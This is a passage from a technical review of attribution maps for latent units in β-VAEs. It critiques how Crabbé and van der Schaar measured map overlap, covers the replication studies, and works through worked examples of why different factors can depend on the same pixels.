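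This would give a very coarse map for the dSprites encoder that Crabbé and van der Schaar used. The encoder's last convolutional layer has only 4 by 4 cells, one for every 16 by 16 pixel block of the image, and each cell depends on a region up to 46 pixels wide. A typical dSprites shape would fit within a few cells, so the maps of two units could overlap even if the units depended on different parts of the shape.

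Liu and colleagues tested how the choice of layer affects the results, though for a different task. They used a combined map for all units to locate unusual objects, such as cars, in videos of a pedestrian walkway. Finer maps were not necessarily better. A 25 by 25 grid scored highest, at 0.92 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.91 for a 12 by 12 grid and 0.89 for a 50 by 50 grid.

Setting negative values to zero is harder to justify for latent units than for classifiers. Regions that raise a classifier's output for "cat" are evidence of a cat, but a latent unit's sign is arbitrary. Flipping it in both the encoder and the decoder leaves the model's objective and reconstructions unchanged but reverses the sign of every weight $\alpha_k$. The new map then highlights only the regions that were negative in the old map before zeroing, so two equivalent models could produce maps with no overlap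 for the same unit.

The map also varies from one sampled code to the next, so Liu and colleagues suggest averaging over several samples. A later section describes the training loss they built from the overlap between these maps.

### Maps from the decoder

A latent traversal is the most common way to see what a unit does. Subtracting one image in the traversal from the next gives a map of the pixels that changed. As the step shrinks, this difference divided by the step size approaches the unit's column in the decoder Jacobian.

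For a unit that moves a white shape to the right, the column is positive just beyond the shape's right edge, where pixels turn white, negative along the left edge, where they turn black, and close to zero inside the shape. An encoder map with a black baseline can't show this pattern, because the pixels just beyond the right edge are black in the input and score zero. The two maps would differ even if the encoder and decoder were perfect inverses.

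A traversal covers larger changes than the Jacobian, so its results depend on the step size. If the shape moves by more than its own width, the difference image shows the whole shape in both its old and new positions. The Jacobian avoids this but describes only tiny changes around one code.

Klein and colleagues guess what a unit represents from its traversal, then check the guess against an encoder map. For example, one unit's traversal changed a digit's slant, and its encoder map formed an X, with positive scores along the right-leaning diagonal and negative scores along the other. They note that poor reconstructions make it hard to see what a unit does from its traversal, a problem that encoder maps avoid. Since raising β tends to blur reconstructions, decoder maps could change with β even if the encoder kept using the same pixels.

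### How far saliency maps can be trusted

Saliency maps often look convincing because they highlight an object that a person would also consider important. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the network. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes two of their tests, one that progressively replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and one that trains networks on random labels. If the maps stay the same, they reflect the image rather than anything the network has learned. Some methods failed, and *GANMEX*, a later paper on choosing baselines, attributes this to the use of a uniform baseline.

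In dSprites, if the baseline is black, the factor $x_i-\bar x_i$ is zero for every background pixel, so even an encoder with random weights would produce maps confined to the white shape. A map that traces the shape is therefore no evidence that the unit has learned anything about it. Only the pattern of scores within the shape can give information about the unit.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) cites findings that attribution scores are sensitive to changes in the input and in the model. It notes that most of this research concerned gradient-based methods, which include Gradient SHAP.

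Researchers compare attribution methods with tests such as the deletion test. They replace pixels with a baseline value, starting with those that score highest, and measure how quickly the network's output falls. A faster fall is supposed to mean a more accurate map. Picard and colleagues ran this test on more than 15 attribution methods, using an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline value.

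The same thing happens in a linear model, where the output is $\sum_i w_ix_i$ plus a constant. Setting pixel $i$ to zero removes $w_ix_i$ from the output, so the best ranking uses both the weight and the pixel value, as integrated gradients does. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by an amount that depends on $w_i$ but not on $x_i$, and Picard and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is then optimal. Even in a model this simple, which method does better on the test depends on how pixels are removed.

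They also studied the reverse test, which starts from the baseline and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80 per cent of the score came from images very unlike real photographs. None of the existing baselines they tried both removed information effectively and kept the images realistic.

Crabbé and van der Schaar checked their maps by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with the baseline and measuring how far the code moved. It moved further than when they replaced random pixels. Integrated gradients did best on all three models tested. *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"* repeated this check and confirmed the result.

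The check offers limited support for maps of single latent units, however. None of the three models was a β-VAE, and the scores combined all the units:

$$b_i(x)=\sum_j\mu_j(x)\,a_i(\mu_j,x),$$

with $\mu_j(x)$ standing for unit $j$ of whichever encoder they tested. Errors in the maps of different units can cancel in this sum, so the combined map could be accurate even if the individual maps were not.

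The comparison with random pixels was also easy to pass on one of the models, an autoencoder for MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on black. The baseline was black, so replacing a black pixel changed nothing. Since most randomly chosen pixels are black, even a map that scored the digit's white pixels at random would have beaten a random choice of pixels. A second check, which removed the highest-scoring pixels and trained a new autoencoder, also used MNIST and the combined score.

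A more suitable check would replace the pixels that score highest for one latent unit and measure whether that unit's mean changes more than the other units' means. It would also choose the random pixels from within the shape and repeat the comparison with several baselines.

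## The direct test of whether higher β separates what units attend to

Crabbé and van der Schaar combine the maps of all the latent units by adding them up. This does little harm in an ordinary autoencoder, whose units have no particular meaning. In a disentangled VAE, each unit should stand for one factor, so adding the maps could discard useful information. The researchers therefore ran a test to find out whether a person could identify a unit's factor from its own map, and whether a higher β makes the maps of different units more distinct.

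### 240 models, one number each

They trained β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs (which they call TC-VAEs) on MNIST with three latent units and on dSprites with six. For each dataset and type of model, they set β to 1, 5 or 10 and report 20 training runs per setting, for a total of 120 models per dataset. At β = 1 both types have the same objective, the ordinary ELBO, so a third of these models were ordinary VAEs.

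For every model they calculated a Gradient SHAP map of each unit's mean on the test images, with a black baseline. They then compared the maps of units $i$ and $j$ using the Pearson correlation

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}\big[a_I(\mu_i,X),\,a_I(\mu_j,X)\big]}{\sigma\big[a_I(\mu_i,X)\big]\,\sigma\big[a_I(\mu_j,X)\big]},$$

where $X$ is a random test image and $I$ a random pixel. The calculation pools every pixel of every test image. It gives 1 if one unit's scores are always the same positive multiple of the other's, and −1 if they are always the same negative multiple. Each model's result is the average over all pairs of units, of which there are three for MNIST and 15 for dSprites. Crabbé and van der Schaar read a low average as a sign that the units attend to distinct parts of the image.

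They summarised the trend with a Spearman correlation between β and this average. Spearman's coefficient uses ranks, so it measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, but not how much it rises. Since β has only three values here, many ranks are tied and the coefficient can't go above 0.94.

On MNIST the coefficient was −0.15, so the maps became slightly less alike as β rose. On dSprites it was 0.43, so they became more alike. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that increasing β does not imply that units will attend to distinct parts of the image. They suggest this is because different factors can be read from the same pixels.

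### What the maps looked like

They also inspected the maps of one model per dataset, choosing the one with the lowest average correlation because its units should be the easiest to tell apart. For MNIST this was a β-VAE with β = 10. They describe three patterns that make the maps hard to interpret:

- A unit could respond strongly to one image and hardly at all to a similar one. In the MNIST model, unit 1 did this with two of the test digits.
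- A unit's focus could change completely between similar images. Unit 4 of the dSprites model focused on the inside of one square but only on the edges of another.
- Several units could focus on the same part of an image, which happened on both datasets.

Completeness can explain the first pattern. If a unit tracks slant, and a digit's slant happens to give the same mean as the black baseline, the scores in the map must add up to zero. The map can then be faint even though the unit encodes the slant correctly.

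The least correlated dSprites model was a TC-VAE with β = 1, which is an ordinary VAE. An appendix shows more maps from this model and from another VAE with β = 1. Every dSprites map in the paper therefore comes from a model with no extra pressure to disentangle, so these maps can't show that disentangled units are hard to interpret.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also conclude that adding the maps together loses no interpretable information about individual units. This goes further than their evidence supports, because a map that doesn't identify a factor on its own may still help someone who has also seen the unit's latent traversal, as with the stroke-thickness unit in the previous section.

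### How strong the trends are

If β had no effect and each model counted as one independent observation, Spearman's coefficient would vary around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.092 for $n = 120$ models. The MNIST result is 0.15/0.092, or 1.6 standard deviations, from zero. Chance alone would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about 10 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of any trend. The dSprites result is 4.7 standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance about three times in a million.

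The number of models is uncertain, however, because Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, found that the released code trained five models per setting, not 20. If the published coefficients came from that version of the code, $n$ is 30 for each dataset and the standard deviation rises to 0.186. The table gives the distance from zero in both cases. It also includes a second measure, an entropy, from the paper's appendix.

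| Measure | Dataset | Spearman coefficient with β | Standard deviations from zero, 120 models | Standard deviations from zero, 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between maps | MNIST | −0.15 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Correlation between maps | dSprites | 0.43 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Entropy | MNIST | −0.56 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Entropy | dSprites | −0.76 | 8.3 | 4.1 |

With 30 models, the MNIST trend is indistinguishable from chance. The dSprites trend would still arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, but that is much weaker evidence than a chance of three in a million.

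### Fewer units per pixel

The entropy measures how evenly the units share each pixel. For pixel $i$, unit $j$'s share is the size of its score divided by the total for all units:

$$p_j=\frac{|a_i(\mu_j,x)|}{\sum_k|a_i(\mu_k,x)|},\qquad S=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j.$$

If only one unit depends on a pixel, the entropy $S$ is zero. If three units depend on it equally, $S$ is ln 3, or 1.10. If their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, $S$ is 0.64. Crabbé and van der Schaar averaged $S$ over all pixels that had a nonzero score for at least one unit.

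The average entropy fell as β rose on both datasets, and more consistently than the correlation changed. On dSprites the two measures seem to disagree, because the maps became more alike while each pixel's scores became concentrated in fewer units. Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that correlation ignores the size of the scores. A unit with very small scores can contribute almost nothing to any pixel and still keep the correlation high if its pattern matches the others. Their example is the sixth unit of their dSprites model, which appears inactive compared with the others.

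So the fall in entropy is not good evidence of specialisation either. If six units depend equally on every pixel and one collapses, the entropy drops from 1.79 to 1.61, even though the other five still depend on the same pixels. A second collapse lowers it to 1.39. An entropy of zero could mean that each unit depends on its own pixels or that a single unit depends on all of them. The measured entropies stayed fairly close to the maximum, so several units in these models still depended on each pixel.

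### Repeating the experiment

ReScience C, a journal for replications, published four reproductions of the paper in July 2023. At least three of them support its conclusion that a higher β does not necessarily separate the maps, although the details differ.

Langezaal and colleagues fixed some errors in the released code and ran it with five models per setting, which took about 40 hours of GPU time. On dSprites, the correlation between maps rose with β for both β-VAEs and TC-VAEs. On MNIST, it rose only for β-VAEs. The dSprites result agrees with the original, but the β-VAE result on MNIST does not, because the original correlation fell slightly there.

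Their plots also looked quite different from the original ones, and the spread between runs was large enough that they doubted whether any specific conclusion could be drawn. Their least correlated models were a TC-VAE with β = 10 on MNIST and a β-VAE with β = 5 on dSprites, neither of which matches the original selection. When they asked about the differences, the original authors replied that VAEs are extremely unstable and hard to seed. (Langezaal and colleagues report six units for MNIST and three for dSprites, the reverse of the original paper. This may be a slip, since they used the original code.)

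The maps from their dSprites model partly fill the gap left by the original maps because that model has β above 1. In one of the two images shown, different units still had similar maps, but one model and two images can't establish a general pattern.

Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, found that raising β did not strongly reduce the correlation between units' attribution maps. Their least correlated models had the same type and β as the least correlated models in the original study. They also ran the comparison with integrated gradients, which avoids the random sampling noise of Gradient SHAP. When they added a term to the training loss that acts on the maps, a method described in a later section, the correlation fell clearly as β rose. In *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised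 Models"*, Papp, Wagenbach and colleagues (2023) reran all the original experiments and reported that the results, including the one about β, were reproducible.

These studies make it less likely that the result came from a few lucky runs. They are less useful for judging the design, because Langezaal and colleagues and Pariza and colleagues both reused the original code and measured overlap the same way. Any flaw in the statistic would affect their results too.

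### The sign of a latent unit

The formula for $r_{ij}$ uses signed scores, but the sign of a latent unit is arbitrary. Reversing a unit flips the signs of all the scores in its map and of its correlations with other units, even though the unit still depends on the same pixels to the same degree.

Suppose the maps of three units all have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, so the average is 0.6. Reversing the first unit changes the correlations to −0.6, −0.6 and 0.6, and the average to −0.2. By this measure, the reversed model's units are much better separated, although the two models are equivalent.

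The starting weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, so each unit's final sign is effectively a coin toss. This does more than add noise. With three units, all the signs agree in a quarter of models, and in the rest one unit differs from the other two. In a hypothetical case, raising β increases all three correlations from 0.2 to 0.6 before accounting for signs.

| | Signs agree (one model in four) | One sign differs (three models in four) |
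|---|---|---|
| Low β, correlations of 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| High β, correlations of 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

A random high-β model has a lower average than a random low-β model three times out of four. A rank correlation would therefore suggest that the maps became less alike, even though they became more alike. The same problem occurs with six units, where 50 of the 64 possible combinations of signs give a negative average if the underlying correlations are all equal and positive. The positive trend on dSprites could therefore come from maps that became less alike as β rose. Real maps won't be this uniform, but the example shows that a statistically strong trend in signed correlations can point in the wrong direction.

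The problem also affects the choice of models to inspect. If three units have identical maps except that one has its sign reversed, their average correlation is −0.33, whereas three units that depend on entirely different pixels have an average near zero. Choosing the lowest average would therefore select the model whose units overlap completely, which might be why the "least correlated" models had several units focusing on the same part of an image.

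Crabbé and van der Schaar address this symmetry in another context, where they argue that mirroring the latent space should not change an explanation and prove that their combined map satisfies this condition. The average correlation between signed maps does not satisfy it, but would if they first took the absolute value of each score, as they do in their entropy formula.

The objection applies only if the code follows the published formula, and the two don't always match, since the paper and the code differ on the number of runs. Crabbé's documentation for the released code, *Label-Free XAI*, gives the commands that run this experiment on both datasets. Anyone repeating the experiment could report the correlation with and without absolute values.

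Another complication is that, according to the paper, the encoder's output layer has a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Unit means could then never be negative, so a unit's sign could not be reversed. But the same layer also outputs the logarithm of each standard deviation, so no unit could have a standard deviation below 1. The KL penalty and reconstruction would both discourage larger values, leaving every unit with the same amount of noise. These models would therefore lack the main mechanism thought to produce disentanglement, in which unequal noise gives the axes of a β-VAE their preferred direction.

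The ReLU is probably a mistake in the description, which also lists an ordinary convolution in the dSprites decoder where there should be a layer that enlarges the image. As written, the decoder would produce 16 by 16 pixel images instead of 64 by 64.

### Correlation is not overlap

Even without any reversed signs, the correlation between signed maps can miss complete overlap. Take two independent units whose means follow a standard Gaussian distribution across the dataset, and suppose that each unit spreads its score evenly over the white pixels of the shape. The units depend on exactly the same pixels in every image. If the shape covers 5 per cent of the image, the correlation between the maps depends on how the encoder represents the black baseline:

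| Code for the black image | Correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|
| 0 in both units | 0 |
| 1 in both units | 0.49 |
| 1 in one unit, −1 in the other | −0.49 |

In the first case, each unit's total score is positive for half of the images and negative for the other half. Since the units are independent, the products of their scores cancel out over the dataset. With absolute values the correlation would be 0.62. In the other two cases, the black image shifts all the totals in one direction, which creates a correlation even though the real images haven't changed. Training doesn't directly determine the code for the black image. If β affects that code, the correlation between maps could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to which pixels the units use.

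This also makes it hard to say what counts as a high correlation. In another experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the combined maps of MNIST encoders trained on different tasks and found correlations between 0.31 and 0.44. They interpret these values to mean that the encoders attend to different parts of the image, differing about as much as two people do in where they look. But in the example above, two units that use exactly the same pixels can have a correlation in that range or well below it.

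Collapsed units can also distort the average correlation. The Pearson formula divides by each map's standard deviation, so a map with scores a thousand times smaller than the others counts just as much. With six units, one collapsed unit is involved in 5 of the 15 pairs, and two are involved in 9. Suppose the maps of active units correlate at 0.2 with one another, and the maps of collapsed units correlate at 0.5 with every other map. The average rises from 0.20 to 0.30 with one collapsed unit and to 0.38 with two, although the active units haven't changed. If the collapsed units' correlations were zero instead, the average would fall to 0.13 with one and 0.08 with two.

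Since raising β tends to collapse units, this could produce a trend in either direction. Collapse is less likely to be the whole explanation on dSprites, because Langezaal and colleagues saw the correlation rise there for TC-VAEs too. A TC-VAE puts the extra weight only on total correlation, so raising β is less likely to make it remove information. Still, neither their paper nor the original reports how many units stayed active.

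### β in place of a disentanglement score

Crabbé and van der Schaar state that disentanglement increases with β in their models, but they didn't measure it. Disentanglement scores on dSprites tend to peak at an intermediate β and vary widely between seeds, so some of the models at β = 10 may be less disentangled than models at β = 5 or even β = 1. Three values of β are too few to locate a peak. The rank correlation could also be close to zero even if β affected the maps, because they could become more distinct between β = 1 and β = 5 and then less distinct by β = 10.

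This would have been easy to check on dSprites, because the dataset includes the factor values needed to calculate MIG or DCI. MNIST labels only the digit in each image, not properties such as slant or thickness, so the same check isn't possible there. The model also has only three units to represent ten digits in many styles of handwriting, so each unit probably has to encode several properties at once, whatever the value of β. The MNIST result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when units do separate the factors.

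The experiment is evidence against the claim that raising β always makes the maps of different units less correlated. One reliable exception is enough to refute that claim, and on dSprites both the original study and Langezaal and colleagues found that the correlation rose. Raising β also doesn't guarantee that units will depend on different pixels, but the two-pixel linear model described earlier shows this more clearly than the experiment does.

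Disentanglement may still reduce overlap in some trained networks, or increase it. To find out, one could train many dSprites models at a single β with different seeds, then compare the more and less disentangled models, as measured by both MIG and DCI. Holding β fixed would remove most of its other effects. The comparison would need to exclude collapsed units and use absolute scores from within the shape, preferably with several baselines.

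## Why different factors can depend on the same pixels

On dSprites, an encoder can compute a shape's position and scale from its edges. Crabbé and van der Schaar use this to explain why units that track different factors can depend on the same pixels. They explain this only in words, but a single row of pixels is enough to check it.

### A bar with two edges

Suppose a white bar on a black row runs from a left edge $L$ to a right edge $R$. Its centre is $(L+R)/2$ and its width is $R-L$. The encoder has one unit for the centre and one for the width. If the bar covers pixels 4 to 7, then $L=3$, $R=7$, the centre is 5 and the width is 4. Turning pixel 3 white moves the left edge to 2, which lowers the centre to 4.5 and raises the width to 5. Turning pixel 8 white moves the right edge to 8, which raises the centre to 5.5 and the width to 5.

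| Pixel brightened | Change in centre | Change in width |
|---|---|---|
| Just outside the left edge | −½ | 1 |
| Just outside the right edge | ½ | 1 |

If a pixel's brightness is the fraction of it that the bar covers, brightening it by a tenth produces a tenth of each change, so the two columns are also the gradients of the two units. These gradients are orthogonal, since their dot product is −½ + ½ = 0, and their Pearson correlation over the whole row is also zero. Taking absolute values changes the maps to (½, ½) and (1, 1) and raises this correlation to 1, so discarding the signs makes two seemingly unrelated units look identical.

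The overlap also depends on which properties count as the factors. A unit for the left edge has the map (−1, 0) and a unit for the right edge has the map (0, 1), so they share no pixels. If the factors are centre and width, a code with one unit per edge is entangled, because each edge moves when either factor changes. Disentangling this code would replace the edge units with one unit for centre and one for width, whose maps coincide.

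### Orthogonal columns can share every pixel

The decoder maps behave in the same way. Moving the bar one pixel to the right darkens the left edge and brightens the right one, so the decoder's column for the centre is (−1, 1). Widening the bar by one pixel moves each edge outwards by half a pixel, so the column for the width is (½, ½). These columns are orthogonal even though both units change the same two pixels. The encoder noise that pushes a β-VAE's columns towards orthogonality would therefore not push the units to change different pixels. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) trains image generators to have orthogonal columns, and its method would not separate the units either.

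Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, define both properties with nearly the same formula. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the process that draws the images, its columns are orthogonal when $J^\top J$ is diagonal and disjoint when $|J|^\top|J|$ is diagonal, where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. For the bar,

$$J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad |J|^\top|J|=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

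Disjoint columns are always orthogonal, since no pixel contributes to their dot product, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Leemann and colleagues built a small dataset for each case. FourBars has three bars that change from black to white and a fourth that moves vertically, and each factor changes a separate set of pixels. ColorBar has one bar that varies in colour, width and vertical position, so its factors are orthogonal but not disjoint. They scrambled the factors with a random matrix and tried to recover them by looking for either disjoint or orthogonal gradients. Only the disjoint criterion worked on FourBars, and only the orthogonal criterion worked on ColorBar. The orthogonal criterion failed on FourBars because the factors' gradients were all the same size, and orthogonal gradients of equal size stay orthogonal under any rotation.

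A weaker condition requires only that no two factors affect exactly the same set of pixels. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) call this set a factor's footprint and allow footprints to overlap or lie inside one another. They prove that, under some further assumptions, choosing the rotation with the fewest links between units and observed variables recovers the individual factors. A footprint includes every pixel the factor affects in any image. In dSprites the shape can appear almost anywhere, so position and scale have practically the same footprint, and the result offers little help with them. In the two-pixel version of the bar, the same rule would choose the edges, which need two links, over centre and width, which need four.

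### The overlap changes from image to image

In two dimensions, overlap can depend on the image as well as on the factors. The table gives the overlap between the pixels that two factors change in an image of a white square, treating the square's edges as thin lines. Overlap is the dot product of the two factors' absolute maps divided by the product of the maps' lengths. It is 0 when the factors change no pixels in common and 1 when they change the same pixels in the same proportions.

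| Pair of factors | Upright square | Square turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position | 0 | 1 |
| Horizontal position and scale | 0.71 | 1 |
| Horizontal position and rotation | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Scale and rotation | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Moving an upright square sideways changes only its left and right edges, and moving it up changes only its top and bottom edges. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, either movement changes all four edges equally. So when the signs of the changes are ignored, even two perfect position units will have separate maps for some squares and identical maps for others, and their average overlap depends on the orientations in the test images. If the signs are kept, the overlap is zero for every pair in both columns.

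### Factors with their own regions

Other factors occupy separate parts of the image. In Shapes3D, floor colour changes the floor and wall colour changes the wall. An encoder with one unit for each colour can use different pixels for each, while a unit that mixes the two colours has to use both regions, so disentangling these factors should separate the units' maps.

Suppose a code has one unit for each of two factors, and we rotate it by an angle θ, which mixes the units. If the two original maps have the same length, the overlap of the rotated units' absolute maps is $|\sin2\theta|$ for floor and wall colour and $|\cos2\theta|$ for the bar's centre and width. The maps for centre and width have the same length after standardising these factors if the bar's two edges vary independently by equal amounts.

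| Rotation away from one unit per factor | Floor and wall colour | Centre and width |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (disentangled) | 0 | 1 |
| 15° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 45° (fully mixed) | 1 | 0 |

Disentangling raises the overlap between maps for images like the bar and lowers it for floors and walls, so a study that used only one kind of image could find a trend that doesn't hold for the other. The increase for images like the bar might have contributed to the rising correlation on dSprites, although that study measured signed correlations, and the dot product of the signed maps is zero at every angle in both columns.

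**Redundant pixels.** Separate regions make separate maps possible, but training doesn't guarantee them. Suppose $f$ is the brightness of a floor pixel, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are two wall pixels that are equal in every training image. A floor unit could compute

$$f+\tfrac12w_1-\tfrac12w_2.$$

The wall pixels' contributions always cancel, so the unit tracks the floor perfectly and the training loss is the same as if the unit ignored the wall. The unit's gradient still has a size of ½ on each wall pixel. Integrated gradients would also give these pixels nonzero scores if they differ from the baseline.

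Leemann and colleagues exclude such encoders from their proofs by assuming that the encoder is "lazy", meaning that it doesn't respond to changes in the image that no factor could cause, such as changing $w_1$ without $w_2$. Real training somewhat encourages this. For example, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a small weight decay, which penalises large weights. In a linear encoder, this would favour dropping the two wall weights, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

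Redundant pixels also allow equally good encoders to have different maps. *Disentangled representations* (2021), a study of how to determine sex from the shape of the hip bone, similarly proposes that two accurate classifiers may have different saliency maps when the useful features are scattered and spatially correlated. This doesn't always happen, since the study's average maps were similar across repeated training runs.

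### Evidence from Shapes3D and MPI3D

Leemann and colleagues also tested their criteria on trained β-VAEs. They correlated two factors in the training data, which tends to entangle the units, and then looked for a linear transformation of the learned code that would make its gradients orthogonal or disjoint. The table gives DCI scores averaged over five seeds.

| Dataset | Correlated factors | Original units | Orthogonal gradients | Disjoint gradients |
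|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Floor and background colour | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3D | Orientation and background colour | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Shapes3D | Orientation and size | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| MPI3D-real | Background and object colour | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| MPI3D-real | Background colour and one arm movement | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| MPI3D-real | Two arm movements | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

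On Shapes3D, pushing the gradients apart improved disentanglement in all three cases, most of all for floor and background colour. On MPI3D-real, orthogonality did better than disjointness each time, and for the two arm movements the disjoint criterion scored slightly below the original units. We would expect this pattern if an arm's movements change many of the same pixels while floors and walls have their own. The evidence is only suggestive, because the differences on MPI3D-real are about as large as their standard errors, and neither criterion improved on the original units for β-TCVAEs on that dataset. Leemann and colleagues also say that Shapes3D only roughly satisfies either condition. For instance, a larger object hides more of the floor and wall.

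### Separate objects, shared properties

For images with several objects, *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives each object its own group of latent units, called a slot, and assumes that each pixel depends on at most one slot. It also assumes that the parts of an object share information. An object's position, size and colour can all affect the same pixels, so separate maps show which object a unit belongs to but not which property it tracks.

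To measure violations, they multiply the sizes of two slots' gradients at each pixel and add up the products. The total is zero only if no pixel depends on both slots. Treating the bar's centre and width as one-unit slots gives a total of 1, the same as the off-diagonal entry of $|J|^\top|J|$. They tested three types of model on scenes with two to four simple shapes. Models with lower totals and better reconstructions generally separated the objects better.

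However, these totals describe the decoder. Brady and colleagues found signs that slots also stored information about other objects, which the decoder presumably did not use. An encoder map could therefore cover several objects even if the decoder map covers only one. The maps in *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) have the same limitation. They come from a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps, and they show which areas each latent unit helps to generate, not which areas the encoder uses.

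Their assumption also fails at some pixels. Pixels along the border depend on both objects where one partly hides the other, and a reflective or translucent surface makes pixels over a larger area depend on more than one object.

### Which factors should overlap

The examples suggest a rough ordering of common factors. Most of this ordering is inferred from how the factors change an image, and nobody has measured them all in the same way.

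| Factors | Pixels they change | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting and almost any other factor | Most of the scene | High |
| Hue and brightness of one object | The whole surface | High |
| Position, scale and rotation of one shape | The edges | High on average, but it varies with the shape and its orientation |
| Head angle and any part of a face | The whole head | High |
| Hue and position of one object | The surface for hue, mainly the edges for position | Moderate |
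| Mouth shape and hair colour | Mouth, hair | Low |
| Floor hue and wall hue | Floor, wall | Low, except at the boundary |
| Any property of two objects that never overlap | One object each | Low |

Changes in hue and brightness can be orthogonal even when they affect the same pixel. Brightening a grey pixel changes its red, green and blue values by (1, 1, 1), while shifting it from green towards red changes them by (1, −1, 0). The dot product of these two changes is zero.

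### A test with both kinds of data

Better disentanglement should separate the units' maps if the factors change different pixels in each image and the encoder ignores changes that no factor could cause. More generally, as disentanglement improves, the overlap between the units' maps should approach the overlap between the pixels that the factors change, whether that is low or high. One could test this by extending the comparison proposed in the previous section, between more and less disentangled models trained at the same β, as follows.

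1. Make two datasets with the same number of factors and the same image size. In one, a single rectangle varies in position, width and height. In the other, separate bars vary in brightness. The bars should differ in size, because equal bars would give the encoder's noise little reason to prefer one unit per bar over a mixture.
2. Count a unit as collapsed if, for example, its average KL penalty is below 0.01 nats, and compare only models with the same number of active units.
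3. Match each active unit with a factor. Vu and colleagues use a score that assigns factors to units so that the total mutual information is as high as possible, and the same assignment would work here.
4. Measure the overlap of the absolute encoder maps separately for each image before averaging. *From Core to Detail* (2026) averages its measures of decoder columns over images in the same order. Averaging the maps first would smear a moving shape across the whole image and make almost any two units appear to overlap.
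5. Estimate the factors' own overlap by changing one factor at a time by a small step and recording which pixels change.

The overlap measure from the square example suits this test better than a Pearson correlation. If the floor fills the lower half of an image and the wall fills the upper half, uniform maps of the two regions share no pixels and have a correlation of −1. Maps of two small separate regions also share no pixels, but their correlation would be near zero. The overlap measure is zero in both cases.

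The test can also be run without retraining, by taking a well-disentangled model from each dataset and rotating its active units by known angles. Gradients and integrated gradients are linear in the units, as Leemann and colleagues note, so the maps for the rotated units are mixtures of the original maps. The network and the information in its code stay the same, which isolates the effect of mixing the factors. Overlap should rise with the angle for the bars that vary in brightness, and it should fall for the rectangle when the rotation mixes horizontal position with width.

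If well-disentangled models still have overlapping maps on the dataset of separate bars, redundant pixels are the likely cause. One can check this by changing the brightness of a whole bar and then of single pixels within it. If a unit for a different bar responds to the single pixels but not to the whole bar, it depends on pixels that contain no information about its own factor.

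## Training latent units to depend on different regions

Neither the KL penalty nor the total correlation penalty includes a term for which pixels a unit depends on. Some researchers have added such a term to the training objective, or built decoders in which different units control different pixels. Their results help show whether making units depend on different parts of the image also makes each unit represent a separate factor.

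### A loss on overlapping maps

Liu and colleagues, whose encoder maps come from a convolutional layer, turned the overlap between two maps into a training loss. If $A_c$ and $B_c$ are the scores of two units at cell $c$, the attention disentanglement loss is

$$L_{AD}=2\cdot\frac{\sum_c\min(A_c,B_c)}{\sum_c(A_c+B_c)}.$$

For the maps (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the cell-by-cell minimum is (0, 1, 0), which adds up to 1. The two maps together add up to 4, so the loss is 2 × 1/4, or 0.5. Identical maps give a loss of 1, and maps with no nonzero cells in common give 0.

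The loss also depends on the strength of the maps. If one map is a copy of the other at a tenth of the strength, the loss is only 0.18, although both cover the same cells. Training can therefore reduce the loss by weakening a unit's map as well as by moving it.

Liu and colleagues added this loss, weighted by λ, to the FactorVAE objective and trained the model on dSprites. The table lists each method's best FactorVAE score.

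| Model | Best score (approximate) |
|---|---|
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.73 |
| FactorVAE, γ = 40 | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE with the attention disentanglement loss | 0.90 |

Both FactorVAE models had a reconstruction error of around 40, so the higher score did not come with worse reconstruction. But these are best results on a single metric, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs or the spread between them. If the metric tests the five dSprites factors equally often, each contributes at most 0.2 to the score. A gain of 0.08 could come from correctly classifying an extra 40 per cent of the batches for one factor alone. The metric also doesn't penalise two units for encoding the same factor, so MIG might not have improved.

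Liu and colleagues also show maps for five images, using the two units that respond most strongly to each image. The maps overlapped in the unmodified FactorVAE and covered different areas in the model with the new loss. The separation is unsurprising because the loss trains for it directly. The overlap in the unmodified model suggests that a model can score fairly well on disentanglement while its units attend to the same regions. This agrees with Crabbé and van der Schaar's conclusion, although Liu and colleagues didn't measure the overlap across the dataset.

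Pariza and colleagues' reproduction also showed that training on the maps can change them, but a lower correlation between maps doesn't show that the units follow the factors any better.

### Why the score might rise

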